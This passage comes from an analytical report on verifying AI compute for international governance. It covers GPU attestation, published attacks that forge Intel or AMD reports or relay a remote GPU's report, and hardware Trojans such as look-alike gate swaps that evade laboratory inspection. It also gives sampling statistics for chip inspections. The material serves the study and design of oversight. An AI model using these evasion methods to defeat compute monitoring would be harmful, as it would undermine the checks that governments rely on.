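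Nvidia can also protect several GPUs as one group. On Hopper, the generation that includes the H100, one mode covers all eight GPUs in a server. The links between these GPUs are unencrypted, a weakness that *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) describes, so the host assigns all eight to one customer. Blackwell encrypts the links, but a group is still limited to eight GPUs.

Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, tried this on a server with eight B300 GPUs, which the host can divide into groups of one, two, four or eight. They started two groups of four side by side, and the GPUs in both passed attestation. A software bug stopped them from computing with all eight GPUs as one group. Confidential mode barely slowed the GPUs' arithmetic, but most of the language models they served ran 13% to 27% slower because moving data between the CPU and the GPU took longer. These were mostly single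 runs on borrowed hardware, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

The Rubin generation extends protection to a rack of 72 GPUs, according to Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions*. Attesting dozens of GPUs, CPUs and switches as a single system is one of the new challenges listed for an Nvidia talk in the programme of the CC Summit (2026), a confidential computing conference.

A training run on 100,000 GPUs would need 12,500 groups of eight or about 1,400 racks. Each group can produce its own reports, but the verifier needs other evidence to show how the groups are connected and that they all belong to the declared run.

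Even within one server, the connections between GPUs are a weak point. On the B300, a host program called Fabric Manager sets the routes between them. Yin and Wang found that attestation covers neither the program nor the routes, so the customer has to trust the host. This gap would be serious for a cluster limit, because the routes determine which accelerators can exchange data. Yin and Wang work at Phala, which sells confidential computing, so they had little reason to exaggerate the problem.

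Nvidia designed the system to resist an owner who intercepts traffic between the CPU and the GPU, installs altered firmware or removes the GPU from the server. The threat model excludes an attacker who opens the chip's package to probe the wires or memory inside. Gu and colleagues found that the H100 encrypted the contents of its control messages but left most of the surrounding information readable and changeable, so an attacker might reorder, repeat or drop commands. They reported this to Nvidia and recommended encrypting that information too.

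Sources disagree about whether Blackwell encrypts the GPU's own memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* lists this encryption among Blackwell's improvements, but no cloud provider then offered the chips in confidential mode for testing. Yin and Wang, relying on Gu and colleagues' study of the H100, say access controls protect the memory instead of encryption. The answer matters to an inspector who fears that an owner might open the chip's package.

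### How attackers have defeated deployed systems

Attestation on Nvidia's GPUs depends on the CPU, where researchers have found most of the flaws. Gu and colleagues cite eight papers on security flaws in SEV-SNP and four on TDX, half of them from 2025 or 2026. The number may be rising partly because more researchers now study these systems, but a verifier should still expect new flaws while a chip is in use.

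Some attacks need no special equipment. The blog Unmitigated Risk lists a flaw that Google found in February 2025 in how AMD's CPUs check updates to microcode, the low-level code that controls how a processor carries out instructions. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* describes an attack called Fabricked, in which the host uses motherboard firmware it already controls.

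Battering RAM and TEE.fail, both from 2025, instead use a small device placed between the CPU and its memory. TEE.fail, described by Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), works on current servers with DDR5 memory.

| Attack | Access needed | Special equipment | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD microcode flaw | Administrator's control of the server | None | CPU accepts altered microcode |
| Fabricked | Control of the motherboard firmware | None | Reads protected memory and forges AMD reports |
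| Battering RAM | Physical access to an older server | About $50 | Reads and changes protected memory |
| TEE.fail | Physical access and control of the server's software | Under $1,000 | Forges Intel reports and defeats checks on Nvidia GPUs |

Earlier work had estimated the cost of equipment like TEE.fail's at about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues used second-hand parts and simple soldering tools. The attack works because the CPU encrypts the same data identically each time it is written to the same memory location, so patterns in the encrypted traffic reveal information about the data. The team used these patterns to recover a key that let them sign false Intel reports. Intel's system rated the machine as fully up to date, so a verifier who required the latest security updates would not have detected the attack.

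The team presented a genuine report from a GPU in another computer as if it came from their own GPU, while running their workload with no protection. They did not need to extract a key from the Nvidia GPU. The GPU's report proves that a genuine GPU in confidential mode exists somewhere. The verifier relies on the CPU's report to establish that the virtual machine is using that GPU, and the team could forge the CPU's report.

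An owner with one stolen key can sign reports for many CPUs, so the cost of the attack does not grow with the number of machines. If nobody notices the repeated identity, a $1,000 attack on 10,000 machines costs ten cents per machine. Petrie's licence block does not have this weakness, because it contains no secret key and the attacker would have to edit each chip separately.

Blockchain networks offer the closest precedent for governance, because some of them let strangers join with their own machines and rely on attestation instead of trusting the operator. Using a cheap attack, Chuang and colleagues extracted the master key of one such network, Secret, and showed that a dishonest operator on another, BuilderNet, could use confidential information to profit from trades without being detected. A government that relied on attestation alone would be depending on the same protection that failed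 in these networks.

### How the chip makers responded

Intel and AMD both published replies on 28 October 2025. Intel still treats such physical attacks as outside the scope of what its products defend against (*TEE.fail*, 2025). AMD plans no fix for the same reason (*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025). It also declined to fix another attack that requires access to the motherboard (*SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*).

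AMD has made at least one exception, releasing updates in December 2025 for an attack it considered out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes the flaw, which could let an attacker with physical access run code on the security processor that signs AMD's reports. AMD probably acted because it could repair this flaw with new firmware. Intel, by contrast, told Chuang and colleagues that no microcode update could change its CPUs' memory encryption, so the servers already in use will remain exposed.

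The exclusions also cover some attacks that need no physical access. AMD's *SNPeek* replies to a report on information that leaks through measurable side effects of a program, such as its timing, and describes all the demonstrated techniques as already known and out of scope.

These exclusions are fairly reasonable for ordinary cloud customers. A bank can choose a host with guards and locked doors, and the host has a reputation to protect. Chuang and colleagues recommend that users either check that a CPU is in a secure cloud facility or accept reports only from particular CPUs in safe places. But a government checking an AI company cannot rely on the company's own guards.

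Someone the verifier trusts would therefore have to watch the machines. Aarne proposes combining attestation across a whole data center with access controls and tamper-evident cameras that outsiders can check. He notes that many of the parts exist but lack common standards, so governments cannot yet require them or write precise agreements about them. Such a system could make it much harder to attach a device to a server's memory, but verifiers would lose the main benefit of attestation, which is not having to visit the data center.

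### Keys derived from physical variation

Some proposed remedies try to make the key harder to steal. One, a physical unclonable function (PUF), derives the key from tiny random differences between chips. When a common type of memory cell powers on, small differences between its transistors make it settle at 0 or 1, usually the same value each time. The pattern across thousands of cells differs from chip to chip. The chip can recreate its key from this pattern at each start, so it does not need to store the key in fuses that an attacker could photograph.

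Some cells occasionally settle the other way, so the chip has to correct errors. Suppose each cell has a 5% chance of being wrong, and the chip uses 15 cells for each bit of the key and takes the majority after applying stored correction data. The bit is wrong if at least eight cells are wrong, which has probability

$$\sum_{k=8}^{15}\binom{15}{k}\,0.05^k\,0.95^{15-k}\;\approx\;1.8\times10^{-7}$$

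A 256-bit key would then be wrong about once in 21,000 starts. If a data center restarted 100,000 chips, about five would produce the wrong key, and the verifier could mistake them for tampered chips. Practical designs use stronger error correction.

Despite its name, a physically unclonable function (PUF) can sometimes be cloned. In 2013 Clemens Helfmeier and colleagues read the start-up pattern of one chip and used an ion beam to make a second chip produce the same pattern. This takes skill and expensive equipment, which a government or a large company could afford. A PUF also protects the key only while the chip is switched off. TEE.fail recovered Intel's key while the CPU was using it, so deriving that key from a PUF would not have prevented the attack.

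### Revoking stolen keys

Once a maker knows that a key has been stolen, it can revoke the certificate, and verifiers who check the revocation server will reject later reports. But the theft is hard to detect. The reports that Chuang and colleagues could forge would look genuine, so neither Intel nor the verifier would know which key to revoke. A verifier can look for one identity that appears on two machines at once, but a careful owner would switch off the original machine or use each stolen key only once. Needing a separate stolen key for every machine would at least raise the cost of the fraud.

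Revocation also works poorly when a flaw affects a whole product line. Intel lists three recent server CPU families as vulnerable to TEE.fail. If Intel revoked every key in them, honest owners would lose attestation too, and replacement CPUs with the same memory encryption would have the same weakness.

Whoever runs the revocation server also gains power over the chips' owners. Under government pressure, an American company could revoke the keys of another country's chips or decline to revoke those of a favoured customer. Rival governments would probably want a shared, public record of revocations, with agreed rules for adding to it.

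### Repeated challenges

Frequent challenges limit how long an owner can run a chip in a forbidden state between reports. Suppose the verifier sends challenges at random times, with an average of *λ* per hour. The chance that none arrives during a period of *w* hours is

$$P(\text{no challenge})=e^{-\lambda w}$$

With an average of one challenge per hour, an owner who switches off the approved firmware for six hours would have about a 0.25% chance of escaping detection. The times must be unpredictable, because an owner who knew the schedule could restore the firmware before each challenge.

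Challenging a chip to report its state works only if the forbidden state changes the report. An owner with a stolen key can answer every challenge correctly. An owner can also forward each challenge to a compliant chip and return its response, much as TEE.fail used a GPU in another computer. With a strict time limit, the compliant chip would have to be nearby, but it could still be in the next rack.

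To prevent forwarding, the system must tie the GPU's identity to the connection that carries the workload. TDISP, a newer standard for connecting devices to confidential virtual machines, is meant to do this. A forged CPU report would remain a problem, because the system would still rely on the CPU to report which device it had connected.

### Sharing control of the signing keys

In a threshold signature scheme, *N* parties each hold a share of the private key, and any *k* of them can sign together without ever assembling the complete key. Petrie proposes splitting the regulator's power to sign licences this way. The same method could also protect the maker's firmware-signing key and the key that certifies each device. Anyone who controlled the certifying key could give a fake device an identity that looks genuine.

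A higher *k* makes a signature harder to forge but easier to block. An attacker needs *k* shares to forge a signature, while any *N* − *k* + 1 parties can block one by refusing to take part. If five governments set *k* at four, one corrupt government cannot approve hostile firmware, but any two can block an urgent security update. If they set *k* at three, blocking takes three governments, but three can also approve an update that the other two consider hostile.

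Shared signing also works only if the parties understand what they sign. They would need the firmware's source code and a reproducible build, and a subtle backdoor could still get past all their reviewers.

Several governments could send observers to the factory and jointly sign each chip's public key, so that no single party could certify a false device. This would not prove that the private key inside the chip is secure, because the observers would see only the public key. A hidden circuit could make the chip choose its private key from a short list known to the designer. The public key would still look random, and every government would sign it.

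## Laboratory comparisons of finished chips with their designs

A chip can report a hash of its firmware but not of its transistors, so checking whether the factory followed the layout requires inspecting the silicon. Laboratories have found changes to single logic gates on chips with more than a million gates, but they destroyed the chips in the process, and those chips were much smaller and older than an AI accelerator.

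### How a laboratory photographs a chip

A chip's transistors sit at the bottom, on the silicon. Above them are layers of metal wires, joined by vertical metal plugs called vias. Delayering means removing these layers one by one and photographing each. *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026), a review of 187 papers on reverse-engineering hardware, describes the usual steps.

The laboratory first dissolves the plastic package in acid or mills off the lid. It often cuts one chip in half to measure the thickness and material of each layer. Technicians then remove the layers from another chip using polishing, chemicals or ion beams. They have to keep the surface flat, or one photograph will show parts of two layers. They also have to stop before they damage the next layer. Different layers need different treatment. On one 45-nanometre chip with eleven metal layers, the smallest features ranged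 from 4 micrometres at the top to about 70 nanometres at the bottom. Engineers combined polishing with wet and dry etching to rebuild the layout of a block of that chip measuring about 500 by 100 micrometres.

The details are too small to see with visible light, so the laboratory uses a scanning electron microscope. Each image covers only a tiny area. Software stitches thousands of overlapping images into a complete picture of each layer, then lines up the layers.

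For some checks, photographing the transistor layer is enough. Chip designers build most logic from standard cells, which are ready-made gates in the factory's library, and the pattern of vias and transistors is usually enough to identify each cell. Courbon (2019) rated photographing this layer alone as the cheapest of four approaches, and this method can cover a chip's whole surface.

### The red team and the blue team

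Puschner, Moos and colleagues reported the fullest public test of this approach in *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023). They used four chips that Moos had designed for his doctorate. The chips were manufactured in the 90-, 65-, 40- and 28-nanometre generations, where a smaller number means finer features.

The researchers could not add Trojans to finished chips, so a red team changed the layout files instead, as Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains. A blue team then looked for differences between chip and file without knowing what or where they were. Changing the files instead of the chips does not weaken the test much, because a gate deleted from the file looks the same on the chip as one added by a dishonest factory.

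The red team made ten changes per chip, at random positions. Four simulated adding a logic cell where the file showed only filler, and six simulated replacing one logic cell with another. In total, the red team changed 40 of about 3.4 million cells.

The blue team milled open each package, dissolved the silicon from the back and photographed the underside of the transistor layer, where vias appear as bright dots. Its software flipped the images, which show the chip from behind, corrected distortions from stitching them together, and cut out each cell. Where the design file showed filler, the software looked for vias, which logic cells have and filler does not. It compared each remaining cell with a reference image of the same cell type and flagged for human review any that looked too different.

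| Generation | Area | Cells | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Microscope time | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 2.09 mm² | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 hours | 2 hours |
| 65 nm | 1.85 mm² | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 hours | 3 hours |
| 40 nm | 1.05 mm² | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 hours | 5 hours |
| 28 nm | 0.96 mm² | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 hours | 4 hours |

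The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes. It also raised 517 false alarms, about one in 6,600 cells, which is few enough for a person to review in a day or two. Dust and debris caused some of them, affecting 161 cells. On the 28-nanometre chip, one speck or hair can hide a whole row of cells. The team did not use a clean room or a microscope built for imaging chips, so a better-equipped laboratory could probably do better.

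This is good evidence that a laboratory can find a single altered gate on a small chip if it has the correct layout file. It is weaker evidence that a laboratory could catch a saboteur, because the red team chose its changes at random and a saboteur would choose the ones that are hardest to see. The pictures also showed only the bottom of the chip, so they would not have revealed a change to the wires above.

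### Gates that look the same

Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues reused the same pictures in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026) to study what a more careful saboteur could hide. For each type of cell, they lined up 50 examples and kept the vias that appeared in most of them, which removed dust and noise. They scored each pair of types by the share of vias that matched. If two cells have 16 vias between them and 12 match, the score is 0.75.

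The new method found all 24 replaced cells, including the three the blue team had missed, so the earlier software and noisy images caused those misses. False alarms about replaced cells fell from 343 to 91 on the 28-nanometre chip but rose from 6 to more than 5,000 on the 65-nanometre chip because the software mistook bright specks for vias. Dorschel and colleagues recommend using both methods together.

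The 28-nanometre library has five pairs of cells that do different things but have identical via patterns, so a sharper picture of the vias would not help tell the two cells apart. The 90- and 40-nanometre libraries each have one such pair, and the 65-nanometre library has some that are nearly identical. Most of these pairs are opposites, such as a buffer, which passes its input on unchanged, and an inverter, which flips it.

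To show the danger, Dorschel and colleagues altered layouts of Ibex, the small processor in Parfait's signing module. Swapping two cells in a 28-nanometre version, or three in a 65-nanometre version, made the processor give every program full privileges. They did not manufacture the altered chips, but existing photographs showed what nearly all the cells would look like.

A simple swap of look-alike cells that disables memory protection is easier to find by testing the chip than by inspecting it visually. The tester would notice when an ordinary program succeeded in reading protected memory. To hide the fault behind a secret trigger, a saboteur would need many more swaps, all between look-alike cells. This requirement limits the attack, though nobody has measured by how much.

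Designers can guard against swaps between look-alike cells by telling their tools not to use any cell that looks the same as another. A saboteur could still insert one of the banned cells, but it would look different from the cell it replaced. For the 28-nanometre Ibex, banning nine types of cell increased the area by only 0.013% and the power by only 0.022%. The designers of a licence block could do the same, but only before manufacture and with access to the factory's cell library.

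Dorschel and colleagues expect cells to look more alike as features shrink. The average similarity score was 0.5 at 28 nanometres, compared with 0.35 to 0.37 in the older generations. The prediction is plausible because finer processes force cells into more regular patterns, but it is based on only one 28-nanometre library.

### Changes to doping and small analogue circuits

A saboteur at the factory can also change how a transistor behaves without changing its shape. Factories add small amounts of other elements, called dopants, to silicon to control how it conducts. In 2013 Georg Becker and colleagues showed in theory how altered doping could weaken the random number generator in Intel's processors. The output would still look random and pass the generator's own tests, but it would come from a much smaller set of numbers. Petrie's licence block relies on a random number generator to produce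 nonces that never repeat.

Becker and colleagues expected microscopes to miss the change. A year later, Takeshi Sugawara and colleagues delayered a chip that used the same principle to disguise its circuits and could distinguish all the kinds of doping under an electron microscope. Differently doped regions charge up differently under the beam, so some look brighter. But the team had to photograph the layer where the wires touch the transistors, which could take up to 16 times as many images as a metal layer. Dorschel and colleagues think imaging a whole chip at this quality would be costly.

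In 2016 Kaiyuan Yang and colleagues hid a small analogue circuit, about the size of one gate, in a processor and had a factory make the chip in a 65-nanometre process. The circuit stayed dormant under ordinary programs, but an unusual program could activate it and take full control of the processor. Two years later, Yumin Hou and colleagues proposed a monitor on the chip that would watch for such unusual activity, though a dishonest factory could sabotage the monitor too.

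Comparing the chip with its layout would have a fair chance of exposing the analogue circuit, because the circuit takes up space that the layout shows as empty. The blue team found all 16 added cells in its test, but those were standard cells with familiar vias. Software tuned to them might overlook an unfamiliar shape.

### What an AI accelerator would require

No published study appears to compare a finished chip with its layout for any generation below 28 nanometres. The closest, *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs*, describes a contest on layouts for a 7-nanometre process. Four teams, with 23 designers in total, tried to leave no room for Trojans, and three experts tried to insert them. Even the best layouts still had some exploitable weaknesses, which suggests that a factory could sabotage a modern chip. The contest ended before manufacture, so it did not test whether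 a laboratory would detect the sabotage.

The main die of an Nvidia H100, its central piece of silicon, measures 814 square millimetres, and the blue team needed 36 hours for 0.96 square millimetres of the 28-nanometre chip. By a rough calculation, one microscope working at that rate would need about three and a half years to image the H100's transistor layer. The H100's features are also smaller, so they need smaller pixels. If each pixel had to be a third as wide, there would be nine times as many, and the job would take about 31 years. Fifty microscopes, which a government could afford, could finish in under eight months, but they would check only one layer of one chip, and the process would destroy the chip.

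People would also have to review the false alarms. The H100's 80 billion transistors might form about ten billion cells. At the blue team's false-alarm rate for the 28-nanometre chip, the software would wrongly flag about 2.5 million of them. Reviewing these at a minute each would take one person roughly 20 years of work.

An inspector could instead check only the licence blocks. In Petrie's design, 10,000 copies of the block take up about 0.5% of the transistors, or roughly 4 square millimetres. One microscope could photograph that area in about two months, even with the finer pixels. But this would leave the rest of the accelerator unchecked, and a saboteur could add a path there that bypasses the blocks.

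### Can X-rays or infrared light spare the chip?

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from Oxford, Harack, Trager and colleagues say that no known method can image the tens of billions of transistors in a leading-edge chip without destroying it. They also say that nobody can prove two such chips are identical, so one chip passing inspection does not show that another would. X-ray experiments test the claim about imaging.

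In 2024 a team at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland imaged part of a commercial 7-nanometre chip at a record resolution of 4 nanometres. The team used ptychography, in which a computer combines many X-ray measurements into one sharp image without a lens, as the institute's *New X-ray world record* explains. Repeating this from many angles produces a three-dimensional image without removing any of the chip's layers.

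The limit is speed. The method records about 14,000 resolution elements per second, and Fattaruso, in *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips*, puts the data collection at 40 hours, or 144,000 seconds. If each element is a cube 4 nanometres wide, the volume is

$$14{,}000\times 144{,}000\times(4\ \text{nm})^3\;\approx\;130\ \mu\text{m}^3$$

or a cube about five micrometres wide.

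Coarser methods are faster. *Attentional Ptycho-Tomography (APT) for three-dimensional nanoscale X-ray imaging* (2022) describes a scan of a 16-nanometre chip at Argonne National Laboratory. The scan covered a piece about 25 by 93 micrometres and 4 micrometres deep. At the stated settings, the measurement would have taken about 12 hours, and the first step of the reconstruction took another 362 hours on eight GPUs.

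Both of those experiments used synchrotrons, particle accelerators the size of a large building. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026) reports that a laboratory instrument scanned about 1,200 cubic micrometres of a 130-nanometre chip in just over 10 hours. The same scan had taken about 240 hours with an older detector.

| Method | Region imaged | Time | Whole H100 die at the same speed |
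|---|---|---|---|
| Electron microscope, transistor layer only (28 nm) | 0.96 mm² | 36 hours | 3.5 years |
| Argonne synchrotron (16 nm) | 2,340 µm² | 12 hours | 460 years |
| Laboratory X-ray instrument (130 nm) | 1,200 µm³ | 10 hours | 3,900 years |
| Paul Scherrer Institute synchrotron (7 nm) | 130 µm³ | 40 hours | 140,000 years |

The times in the last column are for one instrument and include only measurement. Those in the last two rows also depend on the assumption that the transistors and wires are five micrometres deep. Fattaruso reports that a stronger beam could, in theory, cut the Swiss team's 40 hours to one hour. At that speed, the whole die would still take about 3,600 years.

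The X-ray experiments were also not entirely "non-destructive", because the Swiss team cut its sample out of the chip. A related technique, laminography, avoids cutting out a small piece by tilting a flat chip in the beam. *Accelerated deep self-supervised ptycho-laminography for three-dimensional nanoscale imaging of integrated circuits* (2023) used data from a 16-nanometre chip, for which earlier work had reported a resolution of 19 nanometres. But laminography misses some angles, which leaves the depth of some features uncertain. The chip must also be thin. An ordinary die is about three quarters of a millimetre thick, and at the X-ray energy in that experiment, silicon that thick would let through less than one X-ray in a billion. Even if the chip stayed whole, the radiation needed for such fine detail would probably damage its transistors.

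X-rays can show the transistors of a modern chip, but only in a tiny sample, so Harack and colleagues are right about a whole chip that its owner wants to keep using.

Infrared light really can spare the chip, because it passes through silicon. In 2023 the hardware designer Andrew "bunnie" Huang described how to photograph chips through the back with a modified digital camera and light with a wavelength of about 1,050 nanometres. An inspector would only have to remove the cooler, if the die has no lid. The smallest detail that a lens can resolve is about

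$$d=\frac{\lambda}{2\,\mathrm{NA}}$$

where *λ* is the wavelength and NA, the numerical aperture, describes how wide a cone of light the lens collects. With a good lens (NA = 0.8), *d* is about 660 nanometres. On an H100, a square of that width holds around 40 transistors, so infrared light cannot reveal a swapped gate.

The imaging could still help inspectors check a licence feature. One copy of Petrie's block would cover a square about 20 micrometres wide, or 30 times the width of these details. An inspector could check that blocks of about the right size were in the right places and that the chip had no large unexplained circuit. Huang suggests combining such pictures with the chip's self-tests. The tests check the small details, and the pictures rule out any extra circuit large enough to fake the results. Dorschel and colleagues mention the more ambitious idea of building tiny optical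 markers into each type of cell so that the types can be told apart under infrared light.

### From photographs back to the source design

Even if a chip matches its layout, the layout may not match the source design that people reviewed. The verifier must also check that the scanned layout matches that design, which is written in a hardware description language such as Verilog. Baker and colleagues call this hardware design attestation and list it as an open problem.

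One approach uses software to identify each cell in the photographs, trace the wires and produce a netlist, which an equivalence checker compares with the RTL. This is harder than checking a netlist from a synthesis tool. The checker usually pairs registers by name, but a netlist recovered from photographs has no names, so the software must work out the pairs from the connections. The netlist will also contain circuits that engineers added after the RTL was written, such as those that distribute the clock or allow factory tests, and somebody has to confirm that each one is harmless.

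Ordinary design tools expect a layout to contain transistors, according to *Comparing Circuit Connectivity Between All-Metal GDS Layouts* by Harris, Larson and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico. The team's layouts from microscope images contained only metal shapes, so they extended commercial tools to compare how the wires connect in two such layouts.

Errors are a bigger obstacle. A misread cell makes the recovered circuit differ from the design, just as a Trojan would. If the software misreads one cell in 10,000, a licence block of about 5,000 cells has about a 39% chance of at least one misread cell, and an accelerator with ten billion cells would have about a million. Petrie's design helps if all the copies of the block have the same internal layout, because the laboratory can then combine thousands of pictures into a clean image of the block and look for copies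 that differ from it.

If the maker provides the layout and the netlist, the verifier can split the problem into three easier comparisons: photographs with layout, layout with netlist, and netlist with RTL. Commercial tools already do the last two. The verifier does not have to trust the files, because a false file should fail one of the comparisons. The photographs would have to show the wires as well as the transistor layer, since a saboteur could rewire the chip without changing any cells.

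Published results in this field also warrant caution. Karadağ and colleagues tried to reproduce the main findings of the 30 papers in their review that had released code or data, and succeeded with seven. The pictures from the 2023 study are a welcome exception, since another team could reuse them and correct the study's conclusions.

### Secret layouts and complicated packages

All three comparisons require files that companies guard closely. The layout belongs to the chip designer, and the cell library usually belongs to the factory. Harack and colleagues expect strong resistance from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips. They also expect it from those companies' governments, which would see a leak as an economic and perhaps a military threat. Even for the academic chips in the 2023 study, confidentiality meant the team could publish only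 reduced, anonymised layout files.

Keeping the design files secret protects a chip's design less than it seems to, because a rich competitor can buy the chip and strip it layer by layer. Commercial laboratories already photograph parts of the latest chips for their customers. But the design files cover the whole chip and would save a competitor years of work.

As a compromise, the maker and the inspectors might run the comparison in a closed room, on computers they both control, and let the inspectors see only the mismatches. The maker would publish a hash of the layout before the inspectors chose a chip, so that it could not change the file afterwards without being detected. The inspectors would still see small pieces of the design whenever they reviewed a false alarm, and checking one accelerator might produce millions of false alarms.

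Harack and colleagues describe two other options. Rival states could monitor the design and manufacture together, if they found a way to protect the secrets, or they could use older, simpler chips that are slower but that a laboratory can check. The second option does not work for a licence block inside an accelerator, because the factory makes the block in the same process as the rest of the accelerator.

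Modern packages take more work to inspect because they contain several dies, and a laboratory has to separate and prepare each one. An H100 package holds stacks of memory dies beside the main die, and Nvidia's Blackwell generation joins two large dies into one GPU. A saboteur might also hide a circuit in a memory stack or in the silicon that connects the dies, where an inspection of the main die would miss it. Ordinary X-ray machines can help because they show details of 300 nanometres to 1 micrometre, which is far too coarse for transistors but fine enough to reveal an extra die or an unexpected connection between dies.

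Chips are also becoming harder to inspect from the back. Infrared inspection and the blue team's method both depend on having only silicon behind the transistors, but some new processes, such as Intel's 18A, put the power wiring there. Infrared light cannot pass through the metal, and a laboratory would have to strip the wiring away before it could photograph the transistors from behind.

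## What a random sample of chips can show

Delayering destroys a chip, so inspectors have to examine a random sample and draw a conclusion about the rest. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that international inspectors evaluate a chip's design and then confirm that a small number of randomly selected chips implement it. The sample size needed depends mostly on how many chips a cheater has to alter.

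### How many chips to inspect

Suppose that a fraction *f* of the chips contain an alteration, and that an inspection of an altered chip spots it with probability *s*. A chip picked at random then exposes the cheating with probability *fs*. If inspectors pick *n* chips, the chance that at least one exposes it is

$$P=1-(1-fs)^n$$

Setting *P* to at least 95% gives the sample size:

$$n\;\geq\;\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-fs)}$$

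The table values each destroyed chip at $40,000. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in 2024 that a Blackwell GPU would cost $30,000 to $40,000. If newer chips cost more, the totals rise in proportion.

| Altered chips | Chance that inspection spots an alteration | Sample for 95% confidence | Price of the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100% | 299 | $12 million |
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 598 | $24 million |
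| 1 in 1,000 | 100% | 2,995 | $120 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 5,990 | $240 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100% | 299,572 | $12 billion |

At $40,000 each, 100,000 accelerators cost $4 billion. An owner who lost a sample of 299 to testing would lose 0.3% of them, which is affordable. But if only one of the 100,000 chips is altered, a sample of 1,000 has just a 1% chance of finding it.

The formula treats each pick as independent, which is accurate as long as the sample is a small part of the stock. If one of a data center's 100,000 chips has been altered, a random sample of *n* chips has an *n*/100,000 chance of including it. Inspectors would have to destroy 95,000 chips to be 95% confident of finding it.

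If a sample of 299 chips is clean, inspectors would probably have found an altered chip if 1% or more of the chips were altered. This does not mean there is a 95% chance that every chip is sound. A data center with 100,000 chips could pass and still contain a few hundred altered ones.

The rows with 50% also assume that the laboratory misses alterations at random, as when a speck of dust hides an altered gate on one chip but not on the next. But a laboratory can also consistently miss certain types of alteration, such as swaps between gates that look the same. If it always finds half the possible types and never finds the other half, a saboteur who picks a type at random has a 50% chance of escaping detection, however many chips the inspectors destroy. A saboteur who knows the laboratory's method will pick a type it cannot detect.

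Laboratory time may be a tighter limit than price. One microscope would take about two months to photograph just the licence blocks on an H100, so 299 chips would take fifty microscopes about a year. Baker and colleagues suggest speeding this up by delayering many chips at once, each to a different depth, so that every layer can be photographed at the same time. This saves time but requires more chips. If a chip has 100 layers, the alteration is in one of them, and inspectors photograph one layer per chip, they have only a 1% chance of detecting the alteration in an altered chip. The sample then grows from 299 chips to 29,956, at a price of $1.2 billion.

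### Violations that need many chips

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes an inspection scheme that takes advantage of how many chips a large training run needs. At random moments, each chip's firmware would save a hash of the part of the neural network then in the chip's memory. The chips' owner would keep records of every training run, including its data and settings. For each hash that inspectors found on a sampled chip, the owner would have to produce the records of a training run that leads to it. One hash from a forbidden run, found on a single chip, could therefore expose the whole run.

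Inspectors would check each sampled chip's serial number, read its hashes and look for signs of tampering. Shavit argues that most physical attacks damage a chip in ways that are nearly impossible to hide from a later inspection, so inspectors should also catch an owner who disabled the logging on a sampled chip.

Shavit's equation for the sample size has the same form as the one above, with

$$f=\frac{H}{aTC},\qquad s=1-e^{-rM}$$

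Here *H* is the number of operations in the forbidden run, *a* is the number one chip performs in a day, *T* is the length of the run in days, and *C* is the number of chips the owner has. So *f* is the share of the owner's chips that the run needs. Each chip saves an average of *r* hashes per day, and *M* days pass between rounds of inspection. If a chip saves a hash every ten days on average and inspectors come every 30 days, *s* is about 95%.

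Shavit used these values to calculate how many inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching runs of different sizes:

| Operations in the run | H100s needed to finish in a year | Inspections a year, 100,000 chips | Inspections a year, 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.14 × 10<sup>23</sup> (GPT-3) | 10 | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| 9.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 314 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.27 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 4,030 | 60 | 6,020 |
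| 1.3 × 10<sup>28</sup> | 412,000 | Too few chips | 58 |

Larger runs are easier to catch. The guarantee applies only to runs that reach twice the legal limit, because a hash saved before a run passes the limit does not prove a violation. An owner gains little by using fewer chips for longer, since inspectors then have more chances to sample each one. Several owners could each lend a few chips to a shared run. Inspectors would then have to treat the world's chips as one stock and use the last column of the table.

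Shavit estimated that 232 inspectors could find a training run of about 10<sup>25</sup> operations among 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, had 280 active inspectors in 2021. The estimate assumes each inspector checks 1,000 chips a year, which is possible only if they just read logs and look for damage. They would not notice a hardware Trojan built in at the factory to stop the logging, and Shavit leaves such supply-chain attacks out of the paper's scope. If inspectors had to delayer all 232,000 chips in the annual sample, which destroys them, the chips alone would cost about $9 billion a year.

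The scheme also depends on logging features that Harack and colleagues call speculative and not yet available. But the same statistics apply to a licence block. Petrie's design is meant to stop a secret project from unlocking more than 10,000 chips. If the project has a million chips, it must alter at least 1% of them, and a random sample of 299 has a 95% chance of including an altered chip.

### Violations that need only one

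Some forms of cheating require only one altered chip. An owner who extracts one attestation key may be able to sign false reports for many machines, as the TEE.fail attack showed for Intel's CPUs. An altered accelerator could also join a protected cluster and copy the unencrypted data that passes through it. Harack and colleagues accept that random inspection can constrain someone who has to modify a lot of hardware, but they consider it infeasible to guard against this second attack by inspecting finished chips.

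Would a small chance of detection at least deter an owner? Suppose the owner gains *G* by cheating undetected and loses *L* if inspectors find out. Cheating doesn't pay if

$$P\,L>(1-P)\,G$$

At a 95% chance of detection, the loss from being caught only has to exceed about a nineteenth of the gain from cheating undetected to deter cheating. At a 1% chance, it has to exceed 99 times the gain, and few penalties are that large when the gain is a lead in AI.

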